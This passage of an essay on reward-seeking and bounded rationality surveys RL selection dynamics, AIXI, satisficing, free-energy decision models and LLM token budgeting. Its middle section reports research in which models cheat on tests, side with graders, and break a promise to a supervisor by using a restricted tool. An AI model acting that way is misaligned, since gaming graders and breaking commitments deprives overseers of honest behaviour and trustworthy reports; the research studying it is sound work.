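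A robot that receives reward for collecting rubbish might therefore end up with a rule such as "if the rubbish detector fires near the centre of view, grab". It would earn reward without representing reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) discusses this example and suggests describing language models as collections of such patterns, which gain or lose influence during training. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right. During training, the descriptions "wants the coin", "wants reward" and "runs right" all predicted the same behaviour.

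Selection also depends on where the model starts. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviour that is already common gains most. Suppose a program follows rule A 60 per cent of the time, rule B 10 per cent and rule C the rest. A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.7. In the simplest version of the training method, each rule has a score that sets its probability, and the score changes in proportion to the rule's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. The score for A rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 units and the score for B by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. A becomes even more common relative to B although both earn the same reward, so the reward function alone is not enough to predict what the system will end up doing.

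### Which traits spread during training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) quantifies this selection with the Price equation. Biologists use the equation to divide a change in the average value of a trait in a population into the effect of selection, which depends on how the trait correlates with success, and the effect of changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and the grader accepts 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others. If answers multiplied in proportion to these acceptance rates, the trait's share would rise from one half to two thirds. This would happen even if the trait did not help make the answers correct but tended to accompany something that did.

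In one experiment, the traits were features of a language model's internal activity, extracted with a sparse autoencoder. The researchers measured the features at the model's twelfth layer and trained only later layers, on school mathematics problems. The features of a given text therefore could not change, so any shift in their average had to come from selection among texts. Over 20 training steps, a feature's initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of its change, but did not reliably predict the size or path. The model's accuracy kept improving after the features levelled off. The experiment supports the view that training selects whatever correlates with reward at the start, but it compared only three features.

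Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They aim to replace verbal arguments about what training favours with measurements. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

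For example, suppose a model goes through 1,000 training episodes spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind can gain strength in at most 100 episodes, whereas a habit of working out what the grader wants could gain strength in all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical toy model, finds that enough variety can compensate for a very low initial probability of reasoning about reward. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

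Van der Weij and colleagues offer a way to predict which traits will become more common under given conditions. The convergence claim should take this form, rather than predict a final state as the optimisation principle does. If their prediction about variety is right, training could produce systems that pursue reward, even though Turner was right that it need not. The framework has less bearing on the mechanistic claim, because a trait can be any measurable property of a model, and a change in its frequency does not show how the model makes decisions.

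### Testing for reward-seeking

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a way to distinguish them. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and measures it by changing those beliefs and observing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

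The longer paper on the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains that the researchers don't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. Instead, they train the model further on invented articles, memos and transcripts that present the preference as an established fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so that the model has no behaviour to copy.

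Changing one belief at a time turned out not to work. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. In an early trial, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured one style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and switched. So the final method sets the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents. The measure is

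grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it.

The styles were harmless, such as using single or double quotation marks around text in a program. As a check, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. For a version of the same model that another group had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap rose from 33 percentage points to 86.

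Højmark and colleagues then tested saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, the results changed comparatively little.

A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

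| Checkpoint | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps are more informative than the individual rates, because documents about honesty seem to have made both copies of the early model more honest, whichever preference they described. The late model's 87 per cent was close to its rate without any documents, so the striking result is how honest it became when it learned that honesty was rewarded.

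The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it inferred the grader wanted. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit, but counting such reasoning would have been a poor substitute for the experiment, because the two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders at nearly the same rate. They did so in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts on evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking.

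This is better evidence for the mechanistic claim than most behavioural records, because the researchers intervened on beliefs. If changing a belief about the grader changes the action, that belief helps produce the action. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out effects from other differences between the two sets of documents. But they cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, where suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

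None of this shows that a model calculates the expected reward of each option and picks the highest. A learned habit of doing what graders like would also produce a gap. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward on the current episode is only one of several similar things a model might care about. These motives could lead to different behaviour once no grader is present, so a utility function fitted to the model's behaviour in training could not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards.

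On the convergence claim, the o3 results show movement towards reward-seeking within a single run, more strongly on some evaluations than others, but this may not be general. On 4 December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too limited or too uniform to favour reward-seeking, or the o3 result may reflect something particular to OpenAI's methods. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model for the same number of episodes, some on a few kinds of task and some on many, and compare the grader gaps.

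## Models of agents that pay for computation

Even a system with exactly the goal its designers intended can fall short of the maximum, because finding the best option takes time and computing power, which the optimisation principle leaves out. The booking program in the earlier examples compared two tickets, but a real one may face millions of combinations of trains and fares, some of which sell out while it compares them. Several models include this use of time and computing power in the theory of choice. They differ on whether to optimise the action, the program that selects it, or the balance between utility and effort.

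### AIXI, the ideal without limits

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a reinforcement learning agent with unlimited computing power. It assumes nothing about its environment except that some computer program could generate it. At each step AIXI does the following:

- It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its actions.
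- It gives each program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
- It looks ahead through its possible actions and the responses these programs predict, and takes the action that leads to the highest weighted average of total reward.

For instance, a 100-bit program might predict that a train connection always holds, and a 110-bit program that it will fail next Tuesday. Both fit the record so far, but the shorter one gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight.

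*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to utility functions over whole histories. An optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which is the expected total reward across all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones.

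No machine can run AIXI, because running it would require determining what every program eventually outputs. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify all of those programs.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that a machine cannot always approach the choices of AIXI, as usually defined, even by running more programs for longer. They require an ideal agent to be *limit computable*, meaning that some procedure can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has done so. AIXI fails this requirement partly because two actions may have exactly the same value. Either would do, but it may be impossible to establish that they are tied, because better estimates could keep reversing their order. The usual definition of value also causes difficulty because it assumes that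 the agent's interaction with its environment never stops. Leike and Hutter change that definition and accept any action within a small margin of the best, which makes the resulting agent limit computable. So even in theory, a machine can approach this ideal only if the ideal no longer requires exact maximisation.

In practice the approach would be extremely slow. According to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. Smaller problems can also be impractical to solve exactly. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, note that efficient algorithms find the best policy when the agent knows how its environment works and can see its current state. No efficient exact algorithm is known for when the agent must learn the rules or infer the state.

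Unlimited computation would not guarantee convergence either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts results showing that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its prior (the initial weights on programs) is badly chosen. For example, if the prior gives enough weight to programs in which any untried action leads to disaster, AIXI will never try one and so never learn whether it does. A suitable form of exploration can solve this problem, as it can for the booking program that gave up on connecting tickets after one missed train.

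### Simon and satisficing

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon objected to perfect maximisation as impractical, pointing out that real decision-makers have limited time, memory and powers of calculation. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator. If it compared every possible escape route, the predator would probably eat it before it finished.

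Simon proposed that decision-makers *satisfice*, meaning that they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. Suppose a booking program examines tickets one at a time, the tickets' utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each look reduces the net utility by 2. If the program accepts the first ticket worth at least 80, it examines five tickets on average and gets one worth 90 on average, for an average net utility of 80. If it accepted only a ticket worth at least 98, it would examine 50 on average and get one worth 99 on average, for an average net utility of −1.

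An aspiration level of 80 is the best possible in this example. An agent with a ticket worth 80 would gain 2 on average from another look, which is exactly what the look costs. So one can treat satisficing as maximisation with search costs included. But this calculation requires knowing how the utilities are distributed. A program without that knowledge could use whatever level had worked before, and it would still be satisficing, though not necessarily maximising anything.

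Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), say that Simon's work described real decision-makers well but offered no general account of how a limited agent *should* work. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they could not determine whether the agent should have a different design altogether.

### Choosing the program instead of the action

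Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards of rationality:

- *Perfect rationality*: the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant.
- *Calculative rationality*: it eventually returns what would have been the best action when it started calculating. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- *Metalevel rationality*: for each decision, it carries out the best possible sequence of calculations before acting.
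- *Bounded optimality*: it runs the program that does best on its machine, in the environments it is likely to face.

They favour bounded optimality and define the best program as

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V is the average utility that results from running program l on machine M in the set of environments E. This looks like the optimisation principle from the beginning, but the options are now programs. A program that plays perfect chess too slowly loses on time, and V reflects the loss. At least one program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run.

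The main example in "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) is a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and sends letters to the right bins. It must sort each letter before the next one arrives, and it cannot predict when that will be. In a small version of the problem, three recognition procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers have average values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it does, the machine sorts the current letter using the best answer it has so far.

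If the machine runs the procedures in order, the fastest finishes after 2 seconds and the middle one after 7. The slowest would need until the fourteenth second and never finishes. The next letter has a 50 per cent chance of arriving between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30 per cent chance of arriving later, so the program is worth

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The most accurate procedure alone would be worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it usually runs out of time. The middle procedure alone is also worth 0.25, so running several in sequence gains nothing here. A sequence would help a lot if the machine had a quick procedure worth 0.5 after 1 second and a slow one worth 0.9 after another 5 seconds. Either alone would be worth 0.45, but running the quick one and then the slow one would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61.

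Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is enough when the deadline is known or when utility falls by a fixed amount each second. For uncertain deadlines, they give algorithms that find the best sequence of procedures. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware when around six letters arrived each minute. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. They show that a machine can learn a nearly optimal sequence from experience, under certain assumptions about the learning method.

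Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players repeat the game a known number of times, the only equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither gains by deviating alone) is to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players' memories are small enough relative to the number of rounds. A forecaster who treated such players as slightly imperfect maximisers would therefore miss the possibility of cooperation.

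The weakness of bounded optimality is that the best program is usually impossible to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify the best one for chess. They therefore also propose a weaker standard that tolerates constant factors in speed, much as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms.

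### A price on changing behaviour

Ortega and Braun take a more abstract approach that does not require a description of the machine. They start with the agent's *prior behaviour*, the probability p₀(x) that it would choose each option x without deliberation. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p(x), and the change has a cost.

To find the form of the cost, they consider an agent that narrows down a set of possibilities. They assume that the cost depends only on how probable the remaining part was, that less probable parts cost more to reach, and that the costs of successive steps add up. If one step keeps a part with probability p and the next keeps a fraction q of that, the total cost must satisfy

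cost(pq) = cost(p) + cost(q).

Only a logarithm behaves this way, so the cost is −(1/β) ln p. The parameter β, the inverse temperature that also appears in MacDermott's measure, here sets the cost per unit of information, and a larger β makes deliberation less costly. Narrowing eight equally likely tickets to one means halving the set three times, so it costs three times as much as one halving. Similarly, in physics, squeezing a gas particle into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −ln p.

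On average, changing behaviour from p₀ to p therefore costs 1/β times the *divergence* between them,

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p₀(x)],

which is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. The agent maximises what remains of its expected utility after this cost, the *free energy*:

F(p) = Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀).

The solution is

p*(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) e^(βU(x)).

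Each option's prior probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility, and Z makes the results add up to 1. To check that this is the maximum, one can use the definition of p* to rewrite the free energy as

F(p) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) D(p‖p*).

The agent's behaviour affects only the last term. A divergence is never negative, so F is highest when D(p‖p*) is zero, which happens only when p = p*. The maximum is (1/β) ln Z.

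As an example, take two actions with utilities −2 and 5 and an even prior. At β = 0.1, the exponential factors are e^(−0.2) = 0.819 and e^(0.5) = 1.649, so the agent chooses the better action with probability 1.649 / (0.819 + 1.649) = 0.67. Other values of β give:

| β | Probability of the better action | Expected utility | Cost of deliberation | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no deliberation) | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
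| 0.1 | 0.67 | 2.68 | 0.58 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 4.79 | 1.12 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 4.99 | 0.69 | 4.31 |

The total cost rises and then falls because the agent can settle at most one yes-or-no question, while the cost per unit of information keeps falling. As β grows without limit, the probability of the better action approaches 1, the total cost approaches zero and the free energy approaches 5, the ordinary maximum. The standard model is therefore the special case in which deliberation costs nothing. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) shows that the same limit gives the usual equation for optimal planning over a series of decisions.

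The rule resembles trying options at random and keeping the best. An agent that draws one of the two actions at random m times finds the better one with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵐ. Five draws give 0.97 and ten give 0.999, so in this example raising β by 0.1 has about the same effect as one more draw. Ortega and Braun prove a general result of this kind and conclude that β can represent the number of samples an agent takes. Each draw adds less than the one before. In their example of drawing numbered balls from an urn, with values up to 10 and 0.02 deducted for each draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws.

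Ortega and colleagues describe a simple procedure that follows the exponential rule and resembles satisficing. The agent proposes an option according to its prior behaviour and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far its utility falls below an aspiration level. In the two-action example, the aspiration level is 5. The agent always accepts the better action, and at β = 0.1 it accepts the worse one half of the time and otherwise proposes again. It ends up choosing the better action 67 per cent of the time, without calculating Z or comparing the two actions. The average number of proposals depends on how common good options are, so the agent needs no more proposals on average for a million policies than for a hundred if good options are equally common in both.

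The model is general because it ignores how a particular machine computes, which also makes it less accurate. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, point out that the effort a search takes depends on the method. Finding one name among a thousand takes about ten comparisons in a sorted list but may take a thousand in an unsorted one, although the reduction in uncertainty is the same. They treat the logarithmic cost as a baseline for when nothing is known about the process, and as one special case among many, since entropy is only a proxy for a richer ranking of uncertainty. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) reports a remark by the economist Christopher Sims that this abstraction may suit economists better than psychologists, who want to know where the costs come from.

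### Objections and replies

Critics object that these models still assume optimisation but apply it to a harder problem, since maximising utility minus the cost of computation is more complicated than maximising utility alone. An agent that solved this problem explicitly would need more computing power than a perfectly rational one, and deciding how to solve it efficiently would be a further problem.

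Ortega and Braun reply that the agent searches until its resources run out, without solving the problem, and that an observer describes the resulting choices with the free-energy formula. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, likewise distinguish "as if" models from models of what an agent actually does while reasoning. Ortega and Braun's reply avoids the regress but defends only the descriptive claim. Russell and Subramanian instead have a designer or a learning process look for the best program before the agent has to act, so the agent itself can run fixed procedures without optimising anything. Their proofs that this search converges cover only simple cases such as the mail sorter.

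Some psychologists and economists want to drop optimality altogether. Ortega and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten for the view that decision-makers use collections of simple heuristics. From the outside, this may be hard to distinguish from bounded optimality, because the best program for a limited machine may be a collection of heuristics. The difference shows when the environment changes, because a bounded-optimal designer would choose new heuristics to suit it, whereas habits might stay the same, and adaptation over time needs a separate model.

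A related objection is that deciding how much to think also takes thought. If the booking program has found a ticket worth 70, another look will improve it by 4.5 on average and cost 2. But if working this out costs another 3, the program would do better to look without calculating. This is a serious problem for metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good defined in 1971 as maximising expected utility after allowing for the costs of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than the original decision. Their own standard counts all the time a program uses, including time spent deciding how to think, so it favours rules that need little computation, such as a fixed limit on how far a chess program looks ahead.

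The objection that a free β can fit almost any choice is harder to answer. With two options, known utilities and an even prior, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β. In the example above, if the agent chose the better action 30 per cent of the time, an observer could fit this by setting β to −0.12. Ortega and Braun allow negative values, mainly to represent environments that the agent treats as hostile. An observer can also adjust the prior, or use a different β at each point in a series of decisions.

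As with any utility function, the test is whether a β estimated from some choices predicts others. If an agent chooses the better action 67 per cent of the time when the utilities are −2 and 5, then doubling both utilities should raise this to 80 per cent. Adding a third option to the original two should lower both probabilities but leave their ratio at about 2 to 1. People often violate the second prediction. Ortega and Braun reply that a new option may change the prior and β, and they suggest that changes in β might help to explain Allais's paradox. This is possible, but if β can change whenever the predictions fail, the model predicts very little. It becomes testable when something other than the observed choices determines β, such as a time limit or the number of samples an algorithm draws.

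### Language models and the price of a token

Researchers can measure a language model's computation separately from its choices. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so researchers can count the tokens in those steps and set a budget for them. More tokens often help, but *Think or Not?* (2025) finds that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns and can reduce accuracy.

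*MetaCtrl* (2026) treats such overthinking as a failure to weigh costs against benefits. A model should continue reasoning only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If a correct answer is worth 10 and another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of getting it from 90 to 91 per cent, the model should generate those tokens only if they cost less than 0.1. In *MetaCtrl*, a separate controller makes this decision and reassesses it as the model reasons.

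Developers can also build a penalty for computation into training. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) rewards a model for the usefulness of its reasoning minus a penalty for each token. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) places this method within *resource-rational analysis*, a cognitive science approach that treats limited resources as part of the optimisation problem. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports substantially shorter reasoning at roughly the same accuracy for two small DeepSeek models, though the reduction varied by problem. Because these methods train models to follow the theory, they cannot show that models would follow it without that training.

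Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that models economise even when nobody rewards them for it. Their task resembles finding which two of several switches control a light, given a record of past trials. A model can test each pair of switches in turn, or go through the trials and cross off every pair that doesn't fit. Crossing off pairs can be faster but requires keeping track of more at once. On 3,000 problems with 3 to 16 switches, DeepSeek and Qwen models moved from testing pairs to crossing them off as the number of switches grew. They did so less often, and the Qwen models hardly at all, when the light came on only if the two switches differed (or only if they matched), which makes pairs harder to rule out quickly.

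Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from scaling up reasoning. The change of strategy is clear, but this explanation for it is less certain. They did not independently measure how much computation each strategy takes, so they inferred the trade-off from the behaviour it was meant to explain. A reward for accuracy alone might produce the same change, since testing 120 pairs one by one leaves many chances for error. Hu and colleagues also note that longer reasoning might make up for a limited ability to keep track of information rather than reflect a deliberate use of resources.

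Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, with explicit values and an explicit budget. They gave seven open-weight models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with points for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. The models could answer in any order and skip questions. To maximise its score, a model should favour questions that offer many points for few tokens.

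The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. Later questions received less effort, and the correlation between position and effort went from −0.17 on the shortest exams to −0.48 on the longest. The correlation between points and effort was only 0.00 to 0.11. Fan and colleagues also had each model answer the questions separately with a large budget, to estimate which ones gave it the most points per token. On ten-question exams, the overlap between these questions and the ones the models worked on was 59 per cent, the same as chance. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the large budget.

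When the hardest questions carried the fewest points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower if those questions came first. On 20-question exams, all seven models did worse than when they answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget. When told to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions but did not direct it towards the questions worth more points.

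The free-energy model could describe this behaviour with a prior that strongly favours early questions and a β close to zero. But the same models reason effectively about whichever question they are working on, so no single β describes both how they solve a question and how they choose one. Fan and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues, because a model can adapt its method to a problem without being able to judge whether the problem is worth solving. The results are evidence against assuming that a capable reasoning model will ration its computation by default, although Fan and colleagues did not test the leading closed models.

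Training can improve how models ration computation. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) first taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and whether to attempt it. They then used reinforcement learning on sets of problems that shared a strict token limit. Scores rose under tight token limits, by as much as 417 per cent in mathematics relative to the best alternative using the same base model.

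Another approach is to make choosing what to work on an explicit step. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) introduces an agent that does this. Tested with three frontier models on four benchmarks, it outperformed ordinary agents under direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, and it often kept improving with larger budgets after they had levelled off. Deciding what to do next was evidently worth the computation it took in these tests. But the agent also used more of its budget than the ordinary agents did, so some of the gain may have come from doing more computation rather than choosing it better.

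## Agents that lag behind a changing environment

The free-energy model assumes that utilities stay the same while an agent works out what to do. If they change before it finishes, the agent acts on a policy that suited an earlier situation. The optimisation principle does not describe the agent's behaviour during this lag. In work on such agents, *equilibrium* means one learner's fully adapted behaviour in a fixed environment, and the exponential choice rule describes only that state.

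Suppose the booking program estimates the reliability of a connection from recent punctuality reports, and buys direct tickets when the estimate is below 75 per cent. Over several months, reliability falls from 90 to 60 per cent and then recovers. The estimate averages over the recent past, so it is too high while reliability is falling and too low while it is recovering. The program may still buy connecting tickets when reliability has fallen to 72 per cent, and direct tickets when it has recovered to 78 per cent. An observer who assumed that the program was fully adapted would underestimate the weight it gives to avoiding lateness from the earlier purchases, and overestimate it from the later ones.

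### What an out-of-date policy loses

Grau-Moya and Braun (2013), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, propose a measure of this loss. An agent starts with a policy p₀ that is adapted to its environment. The utility of each option x then changes by ΔU(x), but the agent chooses from p₀ once more before it can respond. If it could adapt fully, it would attain the free energy ΔF = (1/β) ln Z, which is its expected gain minus the cost of changing its policy. *Dissipated utility* is the attainable free energy minus the utility gained with the out-of-date policy:

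U_diss = ΔF − Σ p₀(x)ΔU(x).

The exponential choice rule implies that ΔU(x) = ΔF + (1/β) ln [p₁(x)/p₀(x)], where p₁ is the new equilibrium policy. Substituting this into the definition gives

U_diss = (1/β) D(p₀‖p₁).

The loss is therefore zero if the change leaves the best policy as it was, and positive otherwise.

In the earlier example, the utilities of two actions change by −2 and 5, the starting policy is even, and β = 1. The attainable free energy is 4.31. The old policy gains 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5, so the agent loses 2.81, almost two thirds of what it could have attained.

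If the same change comes in two equal steps, the utilities move by −1 and 2.5 each time. The agent gains 0.75 from the first step with its old policy. It then adapts and chooses the better action with probability 0.971, which gains it another 2.40 when the second step comes. In total it gains about 3.15 and loses 1.16. With more steps the loss continues to shrink:

| Number of equal steps | Utility gained | Utility dissipated |
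|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 3.15 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 3.81 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.12 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 4.29 | 0.02 |

The agent loses nothing in the limit of infinitely slow change. The optimum therefore describes an agent well when its environment changes slowly compared with how fast it adapts.

When the utilities change all at once, greater precision (a higher β) increases this loss. The old policy gains 1.5 whatever β is, but the attainable free energy rises with β, so the loss grows from 0.60 at β = 0.1 to nearly 3.5 when β is very large. In a four-step simulation, Grau-Moya and Braun found that an agent with β = 5 incurred almost all of its loss at the first step, because a single adjustment led it to the right action for the remaining steps. They point out that this depends on the utilities continuing to move in the same direction. If the better action alternated at every step, an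 agent that adapted perfectly but one step late would always be wrong, while an agent that chose at random would be right half the time.

Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, ask why a lagging agent in their model should adapt at all once it has already acted. They answer that adapting helps only if the changes are small enough at each step, and accumulate, so that the last environment is a useful guide to the next. The formulas hold for any changes, but they don't show that adapting was worth the effort.

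The same paper extends the measure to agents that have some time to think between noticing a change and acting. The loss is (1/β) D(p̃‖p₁), where p̃ is the policy the agent has reached when its time runs out. Suppose the agent in the two-action example draws options at random, tests each against an aspiration level of 5, and falls back on its old policy if it accepts none. Its loss is 2.81 with no draws, 1.19 with one, 0.21 with three and 0.03 with five. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which an agent had to pick the brightest of eight light bulbs. The loss was greatest for agents with a high β and few draws, which could have told the bulbs apart well but lacked the time.

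All this applies to agents that cannot predict a change. An agent that expected the change could take the better action in advance and gain the full 5, more than the 4.31 attainable by adapting.

### Jarzynski's equality

In 1997 the physicist Christopher Jarzynski published an equation that connects the behaviour of a lagging system to its equilibrium. Its counterpart for decisions needs only the definition of Z. For a single step, average e^(βΔU) over the policy that the agent is actually using, which is p₀:

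Σ p₀(x) e^(βΔU(x)) = Z = e^(βΔF).

In the example, 0.5 × e⁻² + 0.5 × e⁵ = 74.27, whose logarithm is 4.31. Averaging over the new policy p₁ would give 148.3, which is wrong because the agent has not yet adopted p₁ when the utilities change.

Now let the change come in N equal steps. At step t the agent is still using p₍t−1₎, and it draws an action xₜ from that policy. It then updates:

pₜ(x) = p₍t−1₎(x) e^(βΔU(x)/N) / Zₜ, where Zₜ = Σ p₍t−1₎(x) e^(βΔU(x)/N).

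Over a whole run it gains G = [ΔU(x₁) + … + ΔU(x_N)]/N. Each draw is independent of the others, so the average of e^(βG) is the product Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_N. Applying the update N times multiplies each starting probability by e^(βΔU(x)) and divides it by this same product. Since the final probabilities must add up to 1, the product equals Z. Therefore

average of e^(βG) = e^(βΔF),

however many steps there are. With two steps in the example, Z₁ is 6.275 and Z₂ is 11.836, and their product is again 74.27.

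An observer could thus, in principle, work out what an agent would attain if fully adapted without seeing it in that state. The equality also implies that the agent's average gain cannot exceed ΔF, because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this bound the second law for decision-making, after the second law of thermodynamics.

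The estimate may need many runs, since an average of exponentials can depend on rare events. Suppose the starting policy takes the better action only 1 per cent of the time. The true average is then 1.62. An observer who watches 20 runs has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing the better action, in which case the observer will estimate 0.14.

### Crooks' theorem and hysteresis

A system shows *hysteresis* when its response to the same conditions depends on the order in which they occurred. The booking program shows hysteresis when it buys different tickets at the same level of reliability, depending on whether reliability is falling or rising. A theorem that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s connects the size of this effect to the loss.

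Take a run of actions x through a series of environments. Its mirror image is the same run in reverse, by an agent that starts out adapted to the last environment and goes through the series backwards. According to the theorem,

P_forward(x) / P_backward(x reversed) = e^(βU_diss(x)),

where U_diss(x) is ΔF minus the gain in that particular run. In words, the more utility a run wastes, the more probable it is compared with its mirror image. If no run wastes anything, a recording of the agent's behaviour looks the same in both directions.

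In the two-action example, the agent is taking the action whose utility falls by 2 with probability 0.5, and it then dissipates 4.31 + 2 = 6.31. In the mirror image, an agent adapted to the new utilities is taking the worse action when the utilities return to their old values, which has a probability of only 0.00091. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.5/0.00091 = 549, or e^6.31. The other half of the time, the agent is already taking the better action and gains 5, which is 0.69 more than the attainable average. The mirror image of this run has a probability of 0.999, and the ratio is 0.50, or e^−0.69. So a lucky run can dissipate a negative amount, although the average, 2.81, cannot be negative.

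It is hard to estimate the probability of a whole run from data, so experimenters usually group together all runs with the same gain g:

P_forward(g) / P_backward(−g) = e^(β(ΔF − g)).

Grau-Moya and colleagues simulated the effect with an agent that had to follow a target from position 0 to position 1. When the target jumped halfway through 80 trials, the agent took a few dozen trials to catch up, and its forward and backward paths differed clearly. When the target moved in 23 small steps, the paths were more alike and the agent wasted less.

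### When the relations hold

Hack, Gottwald and Braun (2022), in *Jarzyski's Equality and Crooks' Fluctuation Theorem for General Markov Chains*, separated the mathematical assumptions from the physical ones. They model an agent as a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one and not on the longer history. For a finite set of options, Jarzynski's equality requires that:

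- the agent's next choice depends only on its current choice and the current environment
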